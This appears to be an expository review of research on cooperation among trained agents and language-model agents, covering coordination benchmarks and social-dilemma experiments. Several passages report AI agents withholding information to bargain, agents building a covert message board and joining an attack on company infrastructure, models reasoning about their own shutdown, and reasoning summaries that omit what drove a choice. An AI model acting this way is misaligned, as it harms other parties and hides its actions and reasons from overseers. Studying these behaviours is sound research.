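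An agent could use different mechanisms to pass different tests. A selfish maximiser with a way to communicate could ask a partner to return and announce a stag. Concern for the partner's reward could keep it working after it had received its own. It could react differently to a partner that gives notice before leaving by using a record of the agreement and a rule about what ends it, like the recorded promise between Vera and Paul. An agent that combined all three mechanisms might match the three-year-olds without having a shared intention in Searle's or Gilbert's sense. Children may not use these mechanisms, but their behaviour in these experiments doesn't rule them out.

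Children ask a partner to come back by 18 months, and at about three they begin to react differently if the partner had agreed to play. Reproducing this order is a harder test for a multi-agent reinforcement learning model than reproducing three-year-olds' behavior alone. A designer could reproduce that behavior by writing in a rule about agreements from the start, but the model would not reproduce how children develop it.

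## Whether trained agents can cooperate with partners they have not met

When pairs had to choose the same box, children coordinated faster with each new partner, while chimpanzees took as long as before. Agents trained by self-play can do worse than the chimpanzees because their policies usually stay fixed after training, so they can't learn to coordinate with a new partner whose habits don't fit their own.

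### How a pair gets its own conventions

Suppose two agents, Red and Blue, each choose between meeting points A and B, and each scores 1 if they choose the same point and 0 if they don't. At first both choose at random. If Red happens to go to A slightly more often, A becomes better for Blue, and as Blue shifts towards A, A becomes better for Red too. The pair ends up always meeting at A. A second pair that starts from different random numbers is just as likely to end up at B. Every agent scores 1 with its own partner, but agents from different pairs average 0.5, because in half of such pairings they have learned different points. Researchers call the score with separately trained partners cross-play.

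Longer tasks contain many such choices. If two strangers have to agree on ten of them, each with two equally good options, they will match on all ten only once in 1,024 times.

Trained agents cooperate especially poorly with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. Players score up to 25 points by stacking cards in order, but each sees only the other players' cards and relies on a limited number of hints about their own. Some trained agents came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which a person would be unlikely to guess. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that learning agents from independent training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

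*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) explains why self-play works better in competitive games than in cooperative ones. An opponent keeps looking for new ways to win, so the agent keeps meeting new behaviour. In a cooperative game, partners have no reason to look for another way to cooperate once they have found one.

### Cooking with people

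Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested trained agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, then plate and serve it for 20 points. Some agents trained by self-play, some in a population of learning agents, and others with a program that imitated people. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used part of these recordings to build the program.

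The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves and far worse with a second imitation program, which the researchers had based on the remaining games and reserved for testing. Then 60 people each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with the imitation program scored higher than the other two kinds in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the agents' habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, self-play agents acted as if everyone would walk around the ring in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

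Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, that a clumsy imitation of a person simply leads an agent into more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training one agent on many kitchens to see whether it would learn more general conventions. Jha and colleagues later trained an agent this way.

### Ignoring arbitrary labels

Other-play, which Hengyuan Hu and others introduced in 2020, removes conventions that depend on arbitrary names. During training, the program randomly swaps labels that make no difference to the game, such as A and B, for one of the partners. It then looks for the policy π with the highest average return over all such relabellings φ:

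J(π) = average over φ of R(π, φ(π))

An agent that always goes to A now meets its partner only half the time, because the partner's "A" is equally likely to be B. Suppose a third meeting point, C, gives a reward of 0.9 and cannot be confused with another point. Other-play selects C, because going to A has an expected reward of only 0.5. Team reasoners make the same kind of choice when they prefer a single option worth 9 to three options worth 10. With only A and B, agents that can see each other may still succeed by choosing at random and choosing again whenever they differ. The chance that they are still apart after n tries is (1/2)ⁿ.

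Other-play helps most with partners that were trained the same way. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for a Hanabi agent that combined other-play with some search. The agent averaged 23.9 points with a copy of itself, 23.0 with separately trained agents of its own kind, and 16.4 with unrelated programs. Some of those programs were weak players, so mismatched conventions explain only part of the drop.

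In a 2021 study by Siu and others, people played Hanabi with an agent trained by other-play and with SmartBot, a program whose hand-written rules follow common human conventions. The scores were about the same, but people clearly preferred SmartBot and disliked the other-play agent. In the 2025 study, with 241 people and eight agents, a team's score again only weakly predicted how much people liked the agent. Better predictors included how varied an agent's actions were and how often it made plainly good moves or plainly bad ones, such as discarding a card known to be playable.

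Other-play also discards information that people use. The names of meeting points are rarely arbitrary to people, which is why focal points work.

### Training with varied partners

A designer can instead train an agent with partners that behave differently from one another. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes one such method, fictitious co-play (FCP), which first trains several self-play agents from different random starts and saves copies of each at various stages of training. A new agent then learns to earn as much as possible with the whole pool. If half the pool goes to A and half to B, any fixed choice earns 0.5 on average, while an agent that watches where its partner is heading can earn close to 1, so training favours watching. A related method, CoMeDi, makes the pool more varied by training its members to do badly with one another, with a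 safeguard against deliberate sabotage.

The weakness of these methods is that people may do something no member of the pool does. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and so cooks tomato soup, even though it takes more moves. An FCP agent whose training partners all made onion soup spoils the person's plan. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) likewise found that FCP agents did worse when their test partners were generated by a different procedure from their training partners. Agents trained with the paper's own partners, which have simulated limits on perception and movement, did no worse under the same change, but they have not yet been tested with people.

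### Training in varied places

Jha and colleagues kept self-play but changed the environment in every episode. In their simplest game, two agents have to reach different goal squares. An agent that always starts in the same place can learn a rule such as "the red agent goes up", but this rule fails if the squares move. Agents trained on changing positions scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout they had never seen, compared with 0.955 for a perfect responder.

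Jha and colleagues then built a generator that could produce about 10¹⁷ Overcooked kitchens, trained agents in these varied kitchens, and tested them with 80 people in two kitchens the agents had never seen. These agents scored higher than FCP agents but lower than agents trained by a method called E3T, although the FCP and E3T agents had both trained in the test kitchens. People nevertheless rated the agents from varied kitchens as the most adaptive and enjoyable partners, and collided with them least often. The researchers suggest that these agents may have lost points by giving way so readily when people played badly.

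Training on many maps doesn't remove private conventions altogether. One pair of agents could learn to meet at the more northerly of two points, and another pair at the more westerly. Both rules work on any map, but if the points are placed at random, the rules pick the same point only half the time. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested a game of this kind, in which two agents have to choose the same goal out of two and stay there. Agents trained by Jha's method coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When the positions and partners were both new, they scored about half as much as agents trained by Zhang's method, CECP.

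CECP trains a pool of self-play agents on many maps, then trains a new agent with that pool, again on many maps. The new agent also has to predict the next state of the game from what it has seen and its own next action. It can't do this well without anticipating its partner's move.

In November 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported results with 73 people, who each played a 200-step game of Overcooked with agents trained by six methods. CECP agents scored significantly higher with people than all five alternatives, four of which had trained specifically on the test kitchens. People also rated them as more adaptive and less frustrating. This is the strongest recent result in Overcooked with human partners, although the comparison left out E3T, which had scored highest in the 2025 study. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports strong results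 with people, from agents trained on versions of a game in which some states are blocked.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) did without a pool of training partners. They had language models write policies as computer code and improve them using only self-play scores. These policies achieved the best results yet on Overcooked V2 and Yokai, two benchmarks for cooperation with strangers. When given the conventions that human players use, they also outperformed earlier methods when paired with a Hanabi bot. The partners in these tests were programs, so it is not yet known how well the policies would cooperate with people.

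### Working out what a partner is doing

None of these training methods requires an agent to represent what its partner intends. Bayesian Delegation does so explicitly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, gave each cook a list of subtasks, such as chopping the lettuce or plating the salad, but no training with partners. At every step, a cook does the following:

1. It lists every way of assigning the cooks to the subtasks that are currently possible, including assignments that put both cooks on the same one.
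2. It starts with higher probabilities for assignments that would take less time.
3. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, according to how well each assignment explains everyone's movements.
4. It acts on the most probable assignment. If its partner has a different subtask, it predicts the partner's path and plans around it. If they share one, it plans as though a single controller moved them both, and then does its own part.

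If a cook who is fetching the lettuce is three times as likely to take each step towards it as a cook who is not, seeing three such steps raises the odds that the cook is fetching it from even to 27 to 1. The shared plan in step 4 is close to team reasoning, but a cook can also decide that the team should split up.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with four others. "Uniform priors" updates its beliefs but starts with equal probabilities, and "fixed beliefs" never updates them. "Divide and conquer" never puts two cooks on one subtask, and "greedy" ignores the partner. The table shows the average number of steps to finish a recipe, up to a limit of 100:

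| | With a copy of itself | With a divide-and-conquer partner | With a greedy partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| Uniform priors | 50.4 | 59.9 | 60.7 |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 60.4 | 63.3 |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.6 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 |

Bayesian Delegation had the best average in every column, but its lead with unfamiliar partners was small. The averages in the last two columns have standard errors of about 1.6 steps, so they give little evidence that updating beliefs helped with these partners. Being able to plan a shared subtask mattered much more. The partners were also only partly unfamiliar, since they all used the same list of subtasks. In a separate test, 45 people watched scenes of two cooks and judged what each was doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements better than the other methods did, but it never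 cooked with a person.

Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, recruited 111 people to test a similar planner in another cooking game, in which a dish earned up to 150 points. The planner infers which subtask its partner has chosen, and drops its own choice if the partner has chosen the same one and is closer. Teams of a person and this planner scored about 122 points more than teams of a person and the same planner without the inference (95% confidence interval 70 to 174), though pairs of people scored highest. Like the experiments with mixed teams of people and Imagined We hunters, this is good evidence that inferring a partner's aim helps. But Lim and colleagues point out that a simple rule, leaving a job to whoever is closer, explains the planner's choices.

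### Reading a goal or reacting to a habit

Varied training might lead a network to infer its partner's goal without being designed to, and Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this inside their agents. From a CECP agent's internal activity, a simple classifier could tell whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. With a skilled partner, the agents put an onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to fill it, while with a beginner they finished a pot that needed only one more onion. They also predicted people's movements better than chance. Yet Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents represent a partner's general skill rather than its specific intentions.

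Agents trained with varied partners can cooperate better with unfamiliar ones if they also explicitly predict what their partner will do. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied a cooking game in which each agent sees only the squares around it. The agents trained with computer-generated partners and had separate networks to estimate where a hidden partner was and what it would do. With 12 unfamiliar artificial partners in an open kitchen, the added networks raised the average score from 181.6 to 249.0. Enlarging an older method's network to a similar size didn't help. Among 66 people who each played with three kinds of agent, scores were highest with Yang's, and people most often ranked it the easiest to cooperate with.

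Despite the title, these networks predict positions and actions, not goals. They also learn from the partner's true positions and later actions, which are available in a simulator but usually not in a real kitchen.

Researchers could test whether an agent infers its partner's goal or relies on a learned habit by using a map where the two lead to opposite predictions. Suppose goal A is on the left and goal B is on the right, and in training a partner's first step is towards its goal 90% of the time. On the test map, walls make the route to B start on the left and the route to A start on the right, and partners still take the first step of the correct route 90% of the time. An agent that has to choose a goal after that step will meet its partner only 10% of the time if it has learned "left means A, right means B", but 90% of the time if it infers the goal from the step and the walls. The training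 maps would have to leave out such detours, or include them for only one of the goals, because otherwise the agent could learn a second habit for maps with detours.

A second test would change the agent's internal activity. Yang and colleagues blocked the signal from their prediction networks and found that scores fell most with partners that were often out of sight. This shows that the agent uses information about its partner, but not that the information is about a goal. Researchers could instead record the agent's network activity while its partner heads for A. Later, when the partner is heading for B, they could insert the part of that recording that seems to encode the destination. If that activity represents the partner's goal, the agent should set off for A by whatever route the map requires. If it encodes only the partner's next step, the agent might move aside for a moment but should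 still end up at B.

Researchers could test the same question with people. They could ask a person to start cooking onion soup and switch to tomato soup partway through without telling the agent, then count how many more onions the agent adds after the switch.

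## Whether agents trained on human writing cooperate as people do

The cooking agents had to train with varied partners or in varied kitchens before they could cook with strangers. A large language model can join a game without this training. It learns to predict text, and people write a great deal about promises, favours, blame and excuses, so it might also learn human habits of cooperation.

Language models may fail to cooperate for at least three reasons. A model may reason about how to maximise its own reward and conclude that it should defect. It may lack a skill, such as keeping track of who has asked for what. Or the prompt may suggest a rivalry, for example by showing what every agent has earned. All three lower the group's score, so telling them apart requires experiments that vary the goal, the task or the wording.

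### Fines and rewards

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven copies of a model 20 tokens each in every one of 15 rounds. Each agent joined a group with sanctions or one without, then chose how much to contribute to its group's pool. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6, and the group's members shared it equally. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another member 1 token or take 3 away.

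With all seven agents in one group, each token contributed to the pool returns only 1.6/7 = 0.23 tokens to its contributor, so a free rider gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20. But if each of the other six agents spends one token to punish the free rider, it loses 18 tokens, more than it gained.

The game is based on a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, which is also the source of the human figures below. The models o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Each model played five times, except o1-preview, which played once.

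| | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 15 or more | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 86% in the final rounds | near zero in the final rounds |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 92% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 77% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 11% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 44% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 24% | 69% |

Llama contributed about as much as people but relied much less on punishment. It used 0.06 punishments for every reward, while people used 1.66. Sanctions probably explain much of what people contributed. In ordinary public goods games, people start by contributing 40–60% of their tokens and then contribute less, according to *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026).

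o1-mini was most plausibly maximising its own payoff. The prompt gave it no goal, but its output included "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". The contrast with Llama also remained under different payoffs and with a prompt written as a story. But the finding doesn't apply to all reasoning models, because o3-mini at low and medium effort settled on contributing about 10 tokens and seldom free rode.

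Llama's explanations are no better as evidence of a shared intention. In one, it wrote that contributing all 20 tokens would raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This is false unless other agents reward the contribution, because each token contributed returns only 0.23. A model can contribute because it has miscalculated, so a lack of skill may sometimes look like cooperation.

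### Help that costs nothing

In a public goods game, a free rider benefits from not contributing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested models in a setting without this benefit. Ten copies of a model spent 20 rounds on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. The prompt told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue. The researchers ran the experiment five times with each of eight models.

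They also automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program sent all the requests, and the agents had to answer them. In the other, a program answered every request, and the agents had to ask for what they needed. The agents submitted their own finished tasks in both. The table shows completed tasks as a share of the 204 that a program playing perfectly completed:

| | Agents do everything | Program asks | Program answers |
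|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1-mini did badly even when a program answered all its requests, so it lacked skill. OpenAI's o3 could clearly do its own part, but the group failed when it depended on o3 to answer requests. In its private notes, o3 wrote that one piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", and GPT-5-mini proposed swaps. A task needs all four pieces of information, so a single unanswered request holds it up. Agents running o3 answered about 60% of requests. If each request independently has a 60% chance of being answered, all four pieces arrive at the first attempt only 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

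Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini chose to withhold information. The evidence is good for o3 but weaker for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests when the agents did everything themselves. Its score collapsed only when the program sent every holder a request for every missing piece in every round, so it may have struggled to keep up. It also rarely mentioned bargaining or withholding in its notes.

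Sending information left the sender's revenue unchanged, so selfishness alone doesn't explain why o3 withheld it. An agent might still hold out for a trade, but when all ten agents are copies that do the same, they all wait. To test self-interest, the researchers paid the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information it sent. This nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. But o3 also submitted 77% of the tasks it had all the pieces for, up from 45%, so the bonus improved more than its willingness to share.

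To test for rivalry, the researchers hid the board that showed every agent's revenue. GPT-5-mini then completed 49% more tasks, while o3's gain of 22% was within the margin of error. This is some evidence that the board made GPT-5-mini less helpful. However, the same change also hid public messages and the agents' own earlier notes, either of which might have affected the result.

The automated versions therefore isolate skill fairly well, but the tests of self-interest and rivalry isolate those motives less well. The study also found no link between general capability and performance, though eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, are too few to rule one out.

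### A fair share at any risk

A model can also cooperate when there is no reason to. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reported 3,950 games with five models. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p.

An equal split of the target requires 20 units from each player and leaves each with 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Paying is therefore better for the group only when p is above 0.5. In the original experiment with people, half the groups reached the target at p = 0.9 and none did at p = 0.1.

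Six copies of each model played 110 games, ten at each of 11 risk levels from 0 to 1:

| | Average payment at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Share of the best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

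All but Grok paid about 20 at every risk above zero. Very cautious players might do the same, but caution can't explain paying at zero risk, where a payment lowers the player's own payoff and helps nobody. A player motivated by selfishness, concern for the others or rivalry would have no reason to make it.

When asked separately, three of the models mostly identified the better strategy at each risk level, yet they kept paying the same amount, so lack of skill doesn't fully explain the result either. Removing phrases such as "must" reach the target made little difference. When the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude's average payment at zero risk fell from 20.9 to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4. But at p = 0.1 both still paid about 20, although keeping everything was worth 36 on average, compared with 20 under an equal split.

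These models behave as if they follow a rule that group members should contribute their share. That fits Leibo's theory of appropriateness, in which people do what someone like them usually does in such a situation. Huynh and colleagues call the pattern a default and make no claim about what goes on inside the models.

The models reacted to their partners more than the paper's title suggests, but rarely in the way that would have earned the most. In games with five scripted partners, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the models paid, while the risk explained hardly any. When the partners never paid, the target was out of reach, yet Qwen paid 12.1 units even after the history had made failure certain. The models played optimally in only 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the optimum was the equal split.

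Adaptation may be easier in simpler games. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) reports that models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma responded within a few rounds when a partner switched strategy.

Groups of identical agents that do well can also fail when a different model replaces one member. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but five copies with one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually stopped contributing in the last round, so a group on track to contribute exactly the 120 needed would fall short.

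### The same payoffs in other words

Wording can matter much more than it did in the collective-risk game. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to choose between A and B, 20 times for each of two prompts. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if enough others choose B too. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers when the prompt began with the guarantee that A is safe, and in 68.8% when it mentioned that everyone survives if most people choose B.

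The payoffs are the same in both prompts, except that the second doesn't say what happens in an exact tie. A model that worked out the payoffs would therefore give the same answer to both, whatever its objective. If it maximised its own payoff, for example, it would choose A both times. The result shows that wording matters, but because neither prompt mentions a rival, it doesn't show that models treat other agents as rivals when they aren't. A direct test would keep the payoffs fixed and call the other agents teammates in one prompt and competitors in another.

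A prompt can also help agents divide a job. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and were told only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total rises by 50 and may overshoot, so they need to respond differently from one another. Agents given distinct personas and told to "think about what other agents might do" took on complementary roles. Riedl doesn't attribute human-like thinking to the agents, and the roles alone would not justify doing so.

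### Notes in a shared store

Agents can complete a joint task without being aware of each other. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, November 2026) describes runs with four copies of a model, two of which each had half of an arithmetic problem. In one example, one copy had to work out the digit sum of 861298 (34) and the other that of 659838 (39). Both had to report the product, 1,326, but neither knew the other's number. The prompt offered a store for intermediate results without mentioning other agents, although all four copies used the same store.

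The researchers tested nine models, mostly in 50 runs each, and a second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently. They then made the store private in some runs, and in others removed an instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results out of 50 runs, first in the original set-up and then in the rebuilt one:

| Store | Told to check again | One or both of the pair stored a result | Both gave the right answer |
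|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | yes | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Shared | no | 28 and 23 | 1 and 0 |
| Private | yes | 50 and 50 | 0 and 0 |
| Private | no | 27 and 20 | 0 and 0 |

Agents could not succeed jointly with a private store, so the shared store must have carried the information. Without the instruction, agents looked at the store once, found it empty, and didn't look again after their partner had written to it.

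Other models failed for a different reason. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents stored nothing in 100 runs of the original main experiment, so their partners had nothing to find. When the researchers put the missing numbers into the store themselves, the agents used them and succeeded in every run. A low score here is therefore not evidence of selfishness or rivalry.

The successful agents needn't have intended to help anyone. They stored results about as often when nobody else could see them as when others could, much as people take notes for themselves. The prompts were identical, so the agents couldn't have known whether their store was shared, and the experiment doesn't show what they would do if they knew. Of 381 agents that read another agent's entry in the original main experiment, only 21 mentioned another party in their reasoning, and 20 of those did so before they had seen one. In the terms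 of Vesper's minimal architecture, each agent did its own task and the store supplied X.

### What counts as another agent

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments communicated deliberately. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an investigation that found about 1,200 agents on a message board they had made from a shared package cache. It also found that around 700 of these agents took part in an attack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Some agents apparently gave up part of their own chance of success to benefit the group.

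Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, argue that cooperation between AI agents is hard to explain because it is unclear where one agent ends and another begins. Developers can copy a model, branch it partway through a conversation, or train it further. An agent might help a copy because it values the group's success, because the copy shares its goals, or because it can predict what the copy will do. These motives lead to different behaviour in other situations. For example, if a copy's reward conflicts with its own, an agent that values the group should still help, while one that cares only about shared goals should stop.

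The standard theories of choice also disagree about whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two copies with the same information will presumably make the same choice, so each gets 3 if they cooperate or 1 if they defect. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because one copy's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects, and recommends defecting because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does.

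Perrault and Wilder tested three models in a fictional setting where each instance needed credits to stay running. They varied how the other instance was described and whether the choice would be revealed to future partners. GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 credits to an instance described as its "continuation", but almost never did so for a "fork". The two descriptions were otherwise identical, and both instances had the same history. The model gave partners more credits when its choice would be revealed, which suggests that reputation also affected its choices. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. Claude Fable 5.1 gave generously to nearly every partner, whether or not its choice would be revealed.

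Another version of the prompt defined success as a high average score for the model over many runs of the test. A model could then raise its score by cooperating with copies of itself. GPT Sol and GLM became less cooperative, while Claude Fable favoured its copies.

The researchers interpret GPT Sol's sacrifice for its continuation as concern for others that grows with closeness. But if the model treats the continuation as itself, the sacrifice is closer to a person saving for old age. Using the weighted sum a·r₁ + b·r₂ requires first deciding which rewards belong to the agent. Gilbert's account has the same difficulty. If one model plays both Vera and Paul, it is unclear whether Paul needs a partner's consent to put down the table or is only changing his own mind.

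The models' own words don't settle whether they cooperate as people do. GPT Sol's reasoning summaries sometimes omitted a factor that had clearly changed its choices. Similarly, an agent that writes "we" may be describing a group without sharing any intention with it. In the basic version, GLM also mentioned in 19% of its answers that it might be in a test or simulation. Perrault and Wilder present these experiments as illustrations of a method, because small changes in framing can alter what current models do.

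### Training models in social dilemmas

Further training can remove any cooperative habits a model has learned from text. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train several open models in three two-player games. The first was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the actions renamed A and B so that the models couldn't just recall the game. In the second, players divided items that could be worth more to one than to the other, and in the third they could also send messages.

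Suppose ten hats are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. If both claim all the hats, each gets five, and their payoffs are 50 and 5. If the second player claims none, the first gets 100. If the players swap valuations every round, each averages 50 a round when the one who values the hats less always claims none, and 27.5 when both always claim everything.

When each agent learned only from its own reward, the models went from more cooperative to greedy in all three games. They could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a more trusting partner that had not been trained this way. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier evidence that training models to follow moral rules can make them more cooperative but also easier to exploit.

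Piche and colleagues therefore adapted Advantage Alignment, the successor to LOLA that ties concern for a partner to how well the agent has been doing. They judged each move by comparing the return that followed it with the average return from other games with the same random starting conditions. They also had agents play against earlier versions of themselves. The resulting agents earned more together than the greedy ones, and a selfish learner couldn't exploit a fixed copy of them. The method requires the partner's rewards during training but not afterwards.

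This is good evidence that human writing alone doesn't make cooperation stable, and that training can teach a language model to reciprocate. But the models were tested in the games they trained on, so the results don't show whether they would reciprocate in new ones. The same caution applies to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used this method to make one version of GPT-4o "rational" and another "moral". The two versions played differently in three kinds of game, though some of their choices didn't fit their stated beliefs. A stronger test would train a model to divide hats with one partner, then check whether it contributes in the public goods game with six strangers, and whether it stops when they don't.
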